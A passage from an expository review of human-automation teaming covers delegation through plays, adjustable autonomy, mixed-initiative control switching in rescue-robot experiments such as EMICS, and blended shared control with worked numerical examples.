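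An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can specify any part of the plan in more detail. For example, the operator can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed on the way in, and can specify that flight down to single manoeuvres. If the instructions cannot work, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports this. The prototype could produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections.

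Delegating like this requires both sides to understand the play in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman argue that supervisor and agent need a shared model of the tasks, arranged in a hierarchy from whole missions down to simple actions. The software must also take some account of the circumstances. Miller points out that if an aircraft is already circling when the operator calls Airfield Denial, both operator and software should treat takeoff as unnecessary.

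A play specifies what the agent should do, but not how much it may do without checking. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, treats these as separate choices and adds a third, which resources the agent may use. An assistant told only "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one also given instructions about the website, the flight and the car. The assistant also has more autonomy if the itinerary doesn't need approval, or if the spending limit is $5,000 instead of $100.

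Miller lists seven degrees of authority and suggests that a supervisor could give different ones to different parts of the same job. His example is a play in which an aircraft flies over a target and photographs it:

| Part of the play | Authority | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Get an aircraft into the air | Approval | Make a plan, but wait for the supervisor to approve it |
| Fly to the target | Full | Decide and act without reporting |
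| Photograph the target | Recommend | Suggest what to do; the supervisor decides, and chooses who does it |
| Finish the mission | Inform | Decide and act, then report |

The other three degrees are "override", where the agent proceeds unless the supervisor steps in; "monitor", where it only comments on the supervisor's own plan; and "none". Miller warns that an override may come too late or make the system unstable.

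When Miller described the mission planner, nobody had yet tested it rigorously with operators. AFRL later led work on a fuller system called IMPACT, a control station from which one person directs air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) reports that if the operator calls for air surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle by comparing factors such as travel time and fuel. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators could use plays to manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

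Gloria Calhoun, one of IMPACT's designers, has since argued for automation that is "adaptable (not adaptive)". *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) describes how an operator at the IMPACT station can choose anything from manual to fully autonomous control for each vehicle and task. An operator might steer one vehicle towards a suspicious truck by hand while eleven others patrol by themselves. A workload sensor could detect that the operator was busy, but not that the truck was the one task they wanted to keep.

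Operators have asked for more of this freedom. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an earlier study in which Calhoun and colleagues let pilots switch between four modes, from manual control to plays. The participants wanted to use several modes within a single task.

Adjustable autonomy makes it predictable who has control, but the agent's choices within a play can still surprise the person who called it. An operator who made five selections will not know each aircraft's route. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. The Army experiment supports this argument, since displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload. Miller proposes that what the agent reports should depend on what the person delegated. An operator who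 asked for photographs of a building would need to hear that the aircraft could not reach it before dark, but not about every turn on the way.

### Permission and capability

Calling a play is only one way to change what an agent does on its own. In 2004 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who built software for governing teams of agents, distinguished four things a supervisor might adjust: what the agent may do (permissions), what it must do (obligations), what the situation allows anyone to do (possibilities), and what this particular agent is able to do (capabilities).

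Suppose a small drone is watching a building under an instruction not to fly below 50 metres. The supervisor wants to know whether anyone is in a ground-floor room. The drone could easily fly down to the window, so the supervisor only has to change a permission. Lifting the height limit takes effect at once and requires no change to the drone itself.

At night the same change achieves nothing, because the drone's camera cannot see in the dark. No instruction can fix that, so the supervisor has to change a capability, either by fitting a thermal camera or by sending a second drone to light the room. Both options take equipment and time.

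Permission and capability also differ when the supervisor takes them away. If the supervisor restores the height limit, the drone can still physically descend, and only its software stops it from doing so. A drone without a thermal camera cannot film in the dark, whatever its software does. Removing a capability is therefore safer than withdrawing permission where a mistake would be very serious, but a capability is harder to restore if the supervisor needs it ten minutes later.

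If the shutters are closed, no drone can see in, and the supervisor would have to change what is possible by having someone open them. Ordering the drone to report every person it sees would add an obligation.

A supervisor who adjusts the wrong one of the four gets no benefit, or does harm. For example, giving more permission to an agent that lacks the ability does not help, and may lead it to attempt something it does badly.

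### Limits written in advance

The supervisor does not need to be watching when the drone reaches 50 metres. The height limit is a declarative policy, a rule that describes what the agent may or must do without listing the steps for doing it. Bradshaw and colleagues kept such rules outside the agents' programs. Before an agent acts, separate software checks the action against the rules in force. A supervisor can change a rule while the agent is running, without anyone rewriting the agent's code.

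The supervisor decides once that the drone must stay above 50 metres, and the drone can then choose thousands of movements without seeking approval for each one. Friday's users did something similar when they forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, although Friday still decided when to ask them.

Such rules can do more than forbid actions. Miller lists five ways to delegate: a supervisor can set a goal, give a full or partial plan, rule actions out, require particular actions, or state priorities. He uses the word "policy" only for the last of these, and recommends it when supervisors must give orders well in advance for circumstances they mostly cannot anticipate.

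He and his colleagues built such a system for sharing out space on a battlefield communications network. A commander gives each kind of request a value, and the software uses the values to decide which messages go first. In one of his examples, a request for weather information is worth 0.2, or 0.8 if the information comes from a particular satellite and is for a particular reconnaissance task and division. The software checks the rules in order, usually from most to least specific, and applies the first one that matches.

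Commanders also have commanders, whose policies may differ. In Miller's illustration, the first commander's policy gives a request 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and has chosen to replace the lower figure, so it becomes 0.5. The one above values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average, and the request ends up with

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.7}{2} = 0.6$$

All this happens without interrupting any of them.

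### The work of adjusting

The objections to adjustable autonomy mostly concern the supervisor's time. Every change, even one that takes only five selections, requires attention that the supervisor may have to divert from something more urgent. Miller concedes that anyone who has worked with a badly trained subordinate knows that delegating can cause more work than it saves.

Agents also have to wait for the supervisor. A vehicle that has finished its play, or met an obstacle it has no authority to deal with, stands idle until the supervisor reaches it. With a dozen vehicles, one difficult decision can keep several others waiting, and experimenters have measured how much time robots lose this way.

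The supervisor must also notice that a change is needed, and a person supervising an agent that is doing well has little reason to keep watching. In Chiou and colleagues' trials, some operators drifted back to the mode they preferred. Such preferences may depend on the person as much as on the task. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) studied how people's control over their own attention affects the level of automation they choose. They treat such differences as a reason to fit automation to the individual. Adjustable autonomy does let each operator choose, but two operators facing the same emergency may then choose differently for reasons unrelated to it.

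Giving people a choice does not guarantee that they use it well. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied people who controlled uncrewed vehicles with the help of automated advice. Some chose how much information the system gave about its advice, while others received a fixed amount. More information generally helped people judge when to accept the advice, but those who chose the amount were no more accurate than those who did not. They were choosing how much information to receive rather than how much control to keep, but both choices call for a similar judgement about how much help one needs.

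Defenders reply that standing policies remove most of this burden. A supervisor who has written "if you lose the radio link, climb and return to base" does not have to notice the lost link, and the drone does not have to wait. Such a policy still counts as adjustable autonomy, as do Small and colleagues' planned steps.

The reply is convincing for events that somebody foresaw, but weaker for those that nobody did. In Miller's illustration of the network policy, the last rule gives a value of 0.1 to any request that no other rule covers. Suppose engineers install a chemical sensor after the commander has written the list, and it detects a leak. No rule mentions chemical alarms, so the alarm gets 0.1, half the value of a routine weather report. If the network is full, the weather report goes first. The software has followed its instructions exactly, and the commander has no particular reason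 to check.

The commander could change the last rule, but each alternative has a drawback. If unmatched requests go to the front, trivial ones will get ahead of messages the commander ranked. If the software holds them for the commander to judge, the interruptions and waiting return in an emergency, when the commander is likely to be busiest.

If the commander had set a broader policy, giving 0.9 to anything that threatens soldiers' lives, the alarm would have gone first even though nobody had thought of chemical sensors. Miller sees this as the strength of stating priorities instead of specific actions. But the software must then classify a leak as a threat to life, which is a judgement about a case the commander never considered. Miller accepts that specific instructions usually bring results closer to what the commander wants, and would reserve general priorities for unfamiliar situations.

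The same trade-off applies when a policy governs the level of autonomy itself. With a rule such as "Search alone if I have not answered for 60 seconds", the agent only has to track the time. If the rule is "Search alone whenever that would be best", the agent decides when to take control, which is effectively adaptive autonomy. Supervisors who want a policy to cover situations they did not foresee have to move towards the second kind of rule, and so give up some of the predictability that made adjustable autonomy attractive.

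Policies weaken the other two claims as well. A supervisor whose rules handle nearly every change gets little practice at making them, and is left with the rare cases the rules do not fit. There may also be nobody who can explain a particular result. The request that ended up at 0.6 got its value from two commanders' figures, but neither commander chose 0.6 or knew the request existed.

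## The case for letting either take control

Adaptive and adjustable autonomy each let only one party switch control, so the other can do nothing when that party decides badly. Mixed initiative lets both switch control, so each can make up for what the other misses.

Chiou and colleagues argue that letting either the operator or the software take control would be worthwhile even if it made the work no faster. If the radio link fails or something happens to the operator, nobody can hand control to the software. Software that can take over by itself provides a backup, and an operator who is present can still overrule it. But two parties with equal authority can also use it against each other, as happened when Chiou and colleagues tried the arrangement on a real robot.

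### From conversation to robots

Mixed initiative began as an idea about conversation. SCHOLAR, the tutoring program that Carbonell described in 1970, could generate questions for a student and answer the student's questions, so either the program or the student could set the next topic.

By the late 1990s, software designers were arguing over whether programs should work out what users want and do it for them, or give users better tools for doing it themselves. Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested that the two approaches could be combined, with the person and the computer each contributing what they are best suited to, at the most appropriate time. Her example was AIDE, a program for exploring datasets that suggested what to do next and also took directions from the user.

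James Allen, as quoted by Jiang and Arkin, wanted the partners' roles to be "opportunistically negotiated" during the work rather than fixed beforehand. Eric Horvitz emphasized combining contributions from user and software efficiently. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) described dialogue systems in which either the user or the program could introduce a goal.

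Kortenkamp and colleagues brought the term "mixed initiative" to robotics in 1997, for tasks in which a person and a robot trade control. Jiang and Arkin point out that this setting is harder than a conversation. The operator may be far away with a poor view of the site, the radio may drop out, and the site may be dangerous. If control changes hands while a robot is halfway through a narrow gap, the robot may hit the wall, which is worse than the little time a student loses when a tutoring program speaks at the wrong moment.

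### What each side can seize, when and how

Jiang and Arkin define an initiative as any part of the mission that somebody can control. They call it mixed only if the human and the robot may each seize it from the other. They describe a team by what each side can seize, when it does so, and how control passes between them.

For the question of what, they divide a mission into setting a goal, planning how to reach it, and executing the plan. They list the parts that the human can control and the parts that the robot can control, and count how many are on both lists:

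$$n = |I_{\text{Human}} \cap I_{\text{Robot}}|$$

If the human sets goals and plans while the robot only executes, the lists have nothing in common and *n* is 0. If the robot may also change the plan on its own authority, planning is on both lists and *n* is 1.

| Parts on both lists | Jiang and Arkin's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disjoint | The human drives and the robot searches the camera images for victims; neither can take over the other's job |
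| 1 | Slightly joint | The human steers, but the robot can block movement towards an obstacle |
| 2 | Mostly joint | Either can plan and execute, but only the human sets goals |
| 3 | Significantly joint | Either can set goals, change the plan or interrupt its execution |

The lists did not overlap in eight of the sixteen systems that Jiang and Arkin classified, although the designers had called these systems mixed-initiative. One of the eight helped plan the activities of NASA's Mars rovers, but only when a user told it to. The lists shared all three parts in only one system, designed by Adams and colleagues.

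The question of when concerns how the robot recognises that it should step in. A reactive robot responds directly to a sensor reading, for example by braking when an obstacle comes too close. This is fast, but it works only for dangers that a sensor can detect. A deliberative robot estimates the state of the operator, the task and the surroundings, and weighs the likely benefits and drawbacks of taking over. Hybrid robots do both. Jiang and Arkin class Hardin and Goodrich's simulated searchers as reactive because particular events trigger their changes in level of autonomy.

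The way partners hand over the initiative can matter as much as the timing. Jiang and Arkin compare it to handoffs between hospital shifts, where poor communication once led surgeons in Florida to amputate a patient's wrong leg. Partners can coordinate explicitly, with a warning or a request, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. Implicit coordination is quicker but works only when both have the same accurate picture of the situation. Good human teams switch between explicit and implicit coordination as pressure rises. Most of the robots in the survey used neither and took control without notice.

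### Act, ask or do nothing

A program that can step in has to estimate whether the person would want it to. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for this, which he built into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook.

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or arrange a meeting. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

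How good each option is depends on whether the user really has the goal. Horvitz gives every combination a utility between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the user has goal *G*, the expected utility of an option *X* is

$$EU(X) = p\,u(X,G) + (1-p)\,u(X,\neg G)$$

where ¬*G* means that the user does not have the goal. The program chooses the option with the highest result.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a message mentions lunch on Thursday. The utilities might be as follows:

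| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Opening the calendar is ideal if the user wants it, but a nuisance if they are still reading. Asking first takes a moment of the user's time in either case. Doing nothing suits a user with no lunch plans, but a user who has plans must then find the calendar and fill in the details by hand.

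Putting these figures into the formula gives

$$EU(\text{act}) = p, \qquad EU(\text{ask}) = 0.7 + 0.1p, \qquad EU(\text{nothing}) = 0.9 - 0.5p$$

Asking becomes better than doing nothing where the second and third expressions are equal:

$$0.7 + 0.1p = 0.9 - 0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Acting becomes better than asking where the first two are equal:

$$p = 0.7 + 0.1p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

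The program should therefore do nothing below a probability of about 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above that.

| Probability that the user wants to schedule | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 | Act |

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question is more annoying. Suppose its utility drops from 0.7 to 0.5. By the same algebra, the program should now ask only at probabilities between 0.50 and about 0.71. If the utility drops below 0.3, asking is never the best choice, and the program should switch straight from doing nothing to acting at a probability of 0.6. A user in a hurry loses more when help does not come, so the program should stop doing nothing at a lower probability.

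Horvitz expected LookOut to guess wrong sometimes and tried to limit the disruption from its mistakes. If LookOut could not identify a date, it displayed the most likely week. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared after a while. Horvitz also measured how long people liked to spend reading a message before accepting help, and made LookOut wait longer before offering help with long messages. Users could set the thresholds themselves, or start LookOut by hand when it had not offered help.

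An unanswered question from LookOut did little harm because the user went on reading, whereas Friday's unanswered questions had left a whole team waiting. LookOut also took very little control away from anyone, since it began a job that the user had not started, but a robot that steps in may be taking the steering from someone who is using it. Even so, Mutlu teaches Horvitz's principles in a university course on interaction design as the foundational framework for software that acts without waiting for a request.

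### Software that can take the steering

Chiou and colleagues let the software in their rescue robot change who is driving. The program that decides on each change, the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS), runs alongside the navigation software and can switch control from joypad to autonomous navigation or back.

The "expert" in EMICS is the route planner with the clean map. EMICS smooths the difference between that planner's ideal speed and the robot's actual speed, and needs a threshold for how much lost progress justifies switching control between the person and the robot.

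Chiou and colleagues took the answer from their earlier trials, in which only the operator could switch. Each combination of smoothing and threshold predicted a set of switches. They scored it by how far its predictions were from the operators' real switches, with a penalty for false alarms:

$$j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} |\hat{t}_k - t_k| + c\,p$$

Here *t̂* is the predicted time of a switch, *t* is the actual time, *c* is the number of predictions more than five seconds from any actual switch, and *p* is the penalty for each such prediction. Chiou and colleagues used the combination with the lowest total.

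The final version replaces the sharp threshold of 0.07 metres per second with overlapping grades. An error of 0.07 counts as "medium" to a degree of 0.67 and as "large" to a degree of 0.25, so EMICS keeps the current driver. At 0.075 the degrees are 0.33 and 0.50, so EMICS changes the driver. The two degrees are equal at an error of about 0.074. A robot that stalls completely reaches that error at the 22nd reading, two readings later than it reaches the simple threshold.

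When EMICS changes who is driving, the operator hears an alarm like the one for engine failure in an aircraft, then a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and sees a notice on the screen. EMICS also resets the smoothed error and cannot make another change for a couple of seconds. The operator can reverse the change at any time with a button on the joypad.

All this depends on assumptions, which Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The operator must be willing to give up and receive control, and whoever receives it must be able to fix the problem. The planner's ideal must also be the right standard for the task. EMICS cannot check these assumptions with the operator before it acts, because it has no equivalent of LookOut's question.

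### In simulation

The first experiment used a simulated robot in an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres. Sixteen people drove it from one end to the other and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous navigation unreliable. In another, the experimenter gave the operator ten cards with pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether the shapes in each pair were identical. Operators were told to prioritise the cards over driving. Each difficulty came up twice per trial. A good team would switch to the joypad when the scanner was noisy and let the robot drive itself while the operator worked on the cards.

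With mixed initiative, the operators finished the course in 374 seconds on average, compared with 419 when only they could switch. They spent 34.5 seconds instead of 40 on a set of cards, and rated their workload at 33 instead of 44 on a standard questionnaire. Collisions were rare in both conditions and did not differ significantly. The version of the study published in 2021 also includes an adaptive condition, in which the operator's button was disabled and the course took 392 seconds.

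The improvement of 45 seconds is large, but some of it may come from practice, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The trials with operator-only switching came from an experiment that the same people had taken part in seven months earlier, in the same arena and with the same tasks.

EMICS also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of driver in an average mixed-initiative trial. People who had switched often on their own seven months earlier still switched often (correlation 0.85), so sharing the authority hardly changed their habits. EMICS may have helped mainly by letting operators stop worrying. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot" it would do something meaningful. Less worry would explain why they worked faster on the cards, but so would practice.

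### In a real building

In the second experiment, Chiou and colleagues used a real robot on one floor of the computer science building at the University of Birmingham. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, each tried three arrangements: joypad only, operator-only switching, and mixed initiative. The order varied between volunteers, so practice could not favour any one arrangement.

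The operator had to take the robot to the centre of each of three search areas and back to the start. Each area had a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. On leaving each area, the operator marked the victim, the hazard and the robot's path on a paper floor plan, as rescue teams often have to. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

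| Average per trial | Joypad only | Operator-only switching | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366 | 328 | 350 |
| Workload rating | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of driver | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Changes made by EMICS | none | none | 3.4 |

Operators who could switch for themselves were significantly faster than those with only the joypad. Mixed-initiative times fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. With twelve people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that mixed initiative was worse than leaving the switch to the operator. But this comparison, the better controlled of the two, did not reproduce the clear advantage mixed initiative had in the simulation.

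One possible reason is that operators were undoing many of the switches EMICS made. Under mixed initiative, operators made about 11.7 switches per trial, 2.6 more than when they alone had the authority, and EMICS made 3.4. These averages cannot establish who undid what, however. Trials in which EMICS switched more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. Its switching may have slowed people down, or it may have stepped in more for people who were already struggling.

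### Conflict for control

The operators' behaviour explains many of the extra changes. Some drove up to a hazard sign to read the letters or to see it in better light, but the destination they had given the robot was still the centre of the room. EMICS measured progress towards the centre, so a robot heading for the sign registered as making no progress. EMICS then gave control to the navigation software, which set off for the centre. The operator had not finished and took control back with the joypad, and EMICS switched again once enough error had built up.

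The same thing happened in the doorway narrowed by the box. The planner's map did not include the box, so an operator edging past it made slow progress by the planner's standard. EMICS then took control during the manoeuvre, when the operator least wanted to give it up. Many participants told Chiou and colleagues that they generally trusted EMICS and had seen it make sensible changes, but that they felt restricted and found it intrusive at times. Others thought it was unnecessary because they could easily press the button themselves.

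This conflict for control is the main objection to mixed initiative. The pause after each switch did not prevent it, because the disagreement outlasted the pause. A higher threshold would not have removed the cause either. An operator who is busy with a floor plan can produce exactly the same error as one who is reading a sign. The robot needs a new driver in only one of these cases, and no threshold can distinguish them.

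In Jiang and Arkin's terms, the problem arose because the two sides did not share one part of the mission. Both could steer and change who was driving, but only the operator could set the goal. An operator with a joypad can change the goal without informing the system, and EMICS evaluated the steering against an outdated goal. Horvitz (2007), in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, identifies mutual understanding as the core challenge, since people who work together have to agree on what they are doing, who will do each part, and when.

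The same mistake would do less damage under adjustable autonomy. If EMICS could only suggest a change, the operator at the hazard sign could ignore the suggestion and keep reading. Under adaptive autonomy, the operator would lose the steering and be unable to take it back, but control would not switch back and forth. Under mixed initiative, the operator and EMICS can keep taking control from each other while the robot is moving, so that neither has it long enough to finish a manoeuvre.

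One simple remedy is to give the human priority when the two conflict. Adams and colleagues included such a rule in the design that shared all three parts of a mission. It would end the struggle at the hazard sign, and the software could still back up an unconscious operator, who cannot contest its actions. But the software would also have to yield to an operator who is awake and wrong, such as a disoriented pilot pulling the wrong way, so the rule gives up some of the protection that was a reason for sharing authority.

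### Taking the operator's aims into account

Chiou and colleagues proposed instead giving the software more information about the operator. Chiou later worked with Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues on such a system, which adds two estimates to EMICS (*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, 2022).

The software uses a webcam to track the angle of the operator's head and judge whether the operator is attending to the screen. A second program estimates where the operator is trying to go by assigning a probability to each possible destination, based on the length of the path to it and the direction the robot is facing. If an operator steers away from the planned route and towards a known point of interest, the software treats this as exploring.

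The controller checks its rules in order, starting with the most critical, and the first one that applies takes priority:

| Order | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator not attending; robot driving itself | No change |
| 2 | Operator not attending but has the steering; robot moving | Change driver |
| 3 | Operator not attending but has the steering; not exploring | Change driver |
| 4 | Operator has the steering and is exploring | No change |
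| 5 | Error small or medium | No change |
| 6 | Error large; robot not reversing | Change driver |
| 7 | Error large; robot reversing | No change |

The last three rules are the old EMICS, and they now apply only when no rule above them does. An operator who drives up to a known point of interest while watching the screen keeps the steering, however large the error becomes. If the operator turns away while the robot is rolling forward, the software takes over at once, even if the error has not built up.

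Panagopoulos and colleagues compared the two controllers in a simulated disaster site. Thirteen operators drove through it once with each controller, in varying order. They had to inspect three points of interest in one area and two in another, and do a mental rotation task along the way. The experimenters noted each conflict for control they saw, and the operators said aloud when they felt one.

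| Average per trial | EMICS | Hierarchical version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Changes of driver made by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All changes of driver | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish (seconds) | 283 | 272 |
| Workload rating | 43.7 | 40.0 |

The differences in conflicts, changes of driver and collisions were statistically significant, but those in time and workload were not. With EMICS, the driver changed about every ten seconds. Eight of the thirteen operators hit something with EMICS, compared with three with the hierarchical version. The EMICS collisions typically happened while the operator was trying to steer through a tight space and the software kept taking over.

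This is good evidence that much of the conflict came from missing information about the operator and that supplying it helps. Recognising a conflict takes some judgement, but the experimenters and the operators counted similar numbers. The task suited the new controller, since everyone had to explore and EMICS makes no allowance for exploring. Even with the new controller, an average trial of four and a half minutes had nearly five conflicts.

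The estimate of intent also depends on a list of places where the operator might want to go, which were known in advance in the simulation. If an operator in a real ruin steered towards a glove under a beam, the software might class the detour as poor progress because the glove was not on the list, as EMICS did with the hazard signs. Head angle can also mislead, because an operator can face the screen while thinking about something else.

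A larger gap is that Panagopoulos and colleagues did not test operator-only switching. The hierarchical version had fewer conflicts than EMICS, but there are none when only the operator can switch, and in the real building operator-only switching had done at least as well as mixed initiative. Their experiment therefore shows a way to reduce conflicts when authority is shared, but not that sharing it is worthwhile. Panagopoulos and colleagues would also like to repeat the comparison with experts, because people who use such robots in the field have usually had far more training than the participants in a university study.

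Other designers have tried to settle the disagreement before control changes hands. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a manufacturing system by Owan and colleagues in which either party can propose a transfer of control, but the other must agree to it. They also describe a scheme in which operator and software negotiate, and each concedes more as time passes. With a consent rule, the operator at the hazard sign could refuse once and go on reading. But an operator who had fainted or lost the radio link could not agree, so the robot would stand still in the situation for which Chiou and colleagues wanted a backup.

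## The view that control often has no single holder

When the operator and EMICS were competing for control of the steering at the hazard sign, one of them had it at any given moment. In blended control, the robot carries out a mixture of two commands, so perhaps neither party has control. Supporters of an approach called coactive design object more broadly that asking whose turn it is distracts designers from what makes joint work succeed, even when the parties do take turns.

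### A path that neither party chose

In its simplest form, blending takes a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{agent}}$$

Here *u* is the command that the robot carries out and α is the person's share, between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the smoothing factor in EMICS.) At α = 1 the person steers alone, and at α = 0 the agent does. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015), designers of powered wheelchairs have widely adopted this formula.

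Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot is 3 metres from a pillar directly in its way. It will hit the pillar if its centre passes within 0.6 metres of the pillar's centre. The operator steers 20 degrees to the left, while the agent has computed a route 16 degrees to the right. Either course would clear the pillar. Counting left as negative, equal shares give

$$0.5 \times (-20) + 0.5 \times 16 = -2$$

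The robot therefore heads two degrees left of the pillar's centre and drives into it.

| Operator's share (α) | Direction | Distance from the pillar's centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° left | 1.03 m | Clears |
| 0.8 | 12.8° left | 0.66 m | Clears |
| 0.5 | 2° left | 0.10 m | Hits |
| 0.25 | 7° right | 0.37 m | Hits |
| 0 | 16° right | 0.83 m | Clears |

Any share between about 0.12 and 0.77 ends in a collision if both commands stay the same. A real operator would probably notice and push harder to the left, but by then the robot would have less room to turn.

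Trautman uses a similar case to argue that no value of α is satisfactory. Nearly equal shares are unsafe, a large share for the agent overrides an operator whose own route was safe, and a large share for the operator leaves them without help. He proves that averaging is generally not the best compromise when either party has more than one reasonable route. He proposes instead that the agent keep its second-best routes under consideration, so that at the pillar it could give up its route to the right and help the operator pass on the left. He offered this as theory and ran no experiments.

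Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, attribute such failures to blending two independent decisions without evaluating the result. The operator evaluated one route and the planner another, but neither evaluated the blended course between them.

Designers can add a collision guard, which ignores a person's input when that input appears unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If touching the wheel gives the driver full control, the swerve could cause a crash. With blending and a guard, the car continues safely. But when the driver later tries to merge into heavy traffic, the software finds no route that meets its safety limit, and the guard overrides every attempt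 to move.

Blending can also work well. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) reports a test with 14 people in two environments that neither the operator nor the agent knew. The system prevented collisions and improved the operators' performance without ever transferring control completely, so the operator and the agent both shaped the robot's path in the successful runs too.

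### Setting the shares

Many systems change α as the agent becomes more confident about what the person wants. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe how a robot arm can work this out from the movement so far. (They use α for the agent's share, but here it remains the person's.)

The simplest method is to assume that the person wants the nearest object. A better one considers how far out of the way the person would have gone if a given object were the goal. In simplified form, the probability of a goal *G* is

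$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-\left(C_{\text{so far}} + C_{\text{here}\to G} - C_{\text{start}\to G}\right)}$$

*P(G)* is how likely the goal seemed at the start, and each *C* is the cost of a stretch of movement. The last two *C* terms are the costs of the best paths to the goal from the current position and from the starting point, so the exponent is the cost of the detour.

Suppose that a person is steering the arm towards one of two cups, that each centimetre of movement has a cost of 0.2, and that the hand has moved 30 centimetres. The first cup was 40 centimetres from the hand's starting point and is now 20 centimetres from the hand, so going to it would mean a detour of 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 centimetres. The second was 60 centimetres from the starting point and is now 31 away, so its detour would be only 1 centimetre. The exponentials of the negative detour costs are e⁻² ≈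 0.14 for the first cup and e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 for the second. If the cups seemed equally likely at first, the second now has a probability of about 0.86, even though the hand is closer to the first.

The agent then needs a measure of confidence. One that Dragan and Srinivasa suggest increases as the hand approaches the predicted goal:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance to the goal and *D* is the distance at which confidence begins to rise above zero. If *D* is 50 centimetres and the agent's share equals its confidence, the person's share is 0.62 at 31 centimetres from the cup, 0.5 at 25 and 0.2 at 10. By then the agent has taken over most of the movement, but control did not pass to it at any single moment.

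A designer can also make the assistance "timid", giving the agent a small share of control even when it is confident, or "aggressive", giving it a large share even when it is unsure. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight people to grasp objects through a robot arm. The participants preferred aggressive help with hard tasks but disagreed about it on easy ones. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the shares should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

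In a feeding task, Javdani and colleagues found that a method that waits until it is confident of the user's goal helped only 31 per cent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping. Their own method helps before it knows the goal. If the user might want any of several bites of food, the robot turns the fork to a useful angle and moves towards all of them. The method also takes the user's input into account when choosing the robot's action, rather than averaging two separate decisions. Users reached their goals faster and used the joystick less with the new method. They preferred it for feeding, but not for a simpler grasping task.

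*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and classed 32 as blending inputs and 12 as trading control. The most common approach, in 41 papers, was optimisation, in which software searches for the action that best satisfies aims such as following the person's input and avoiding obstacles. Because the review searched only for work on shared control and shared autonomy, its figures don't show how common trading is among robots in general.

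The review also describes methods that a single α cannot represent. One group of researchers used a different share for each dimension of movement, so a person might mostly determine where a robot hand goes while the agent mostly determines how it turns. Other systems give each dimension entirely to either the person or the agent. Some recent systems use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible actions. These systems treat the person's command as a noisy version of a good one and remove the noise.

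The evidence that people work well with such systems is more limited than the number of papers suggests. Among studies with more than two participants, the median number of participants was ten, and most experiments lasted less than an hour.

### Depending on each other

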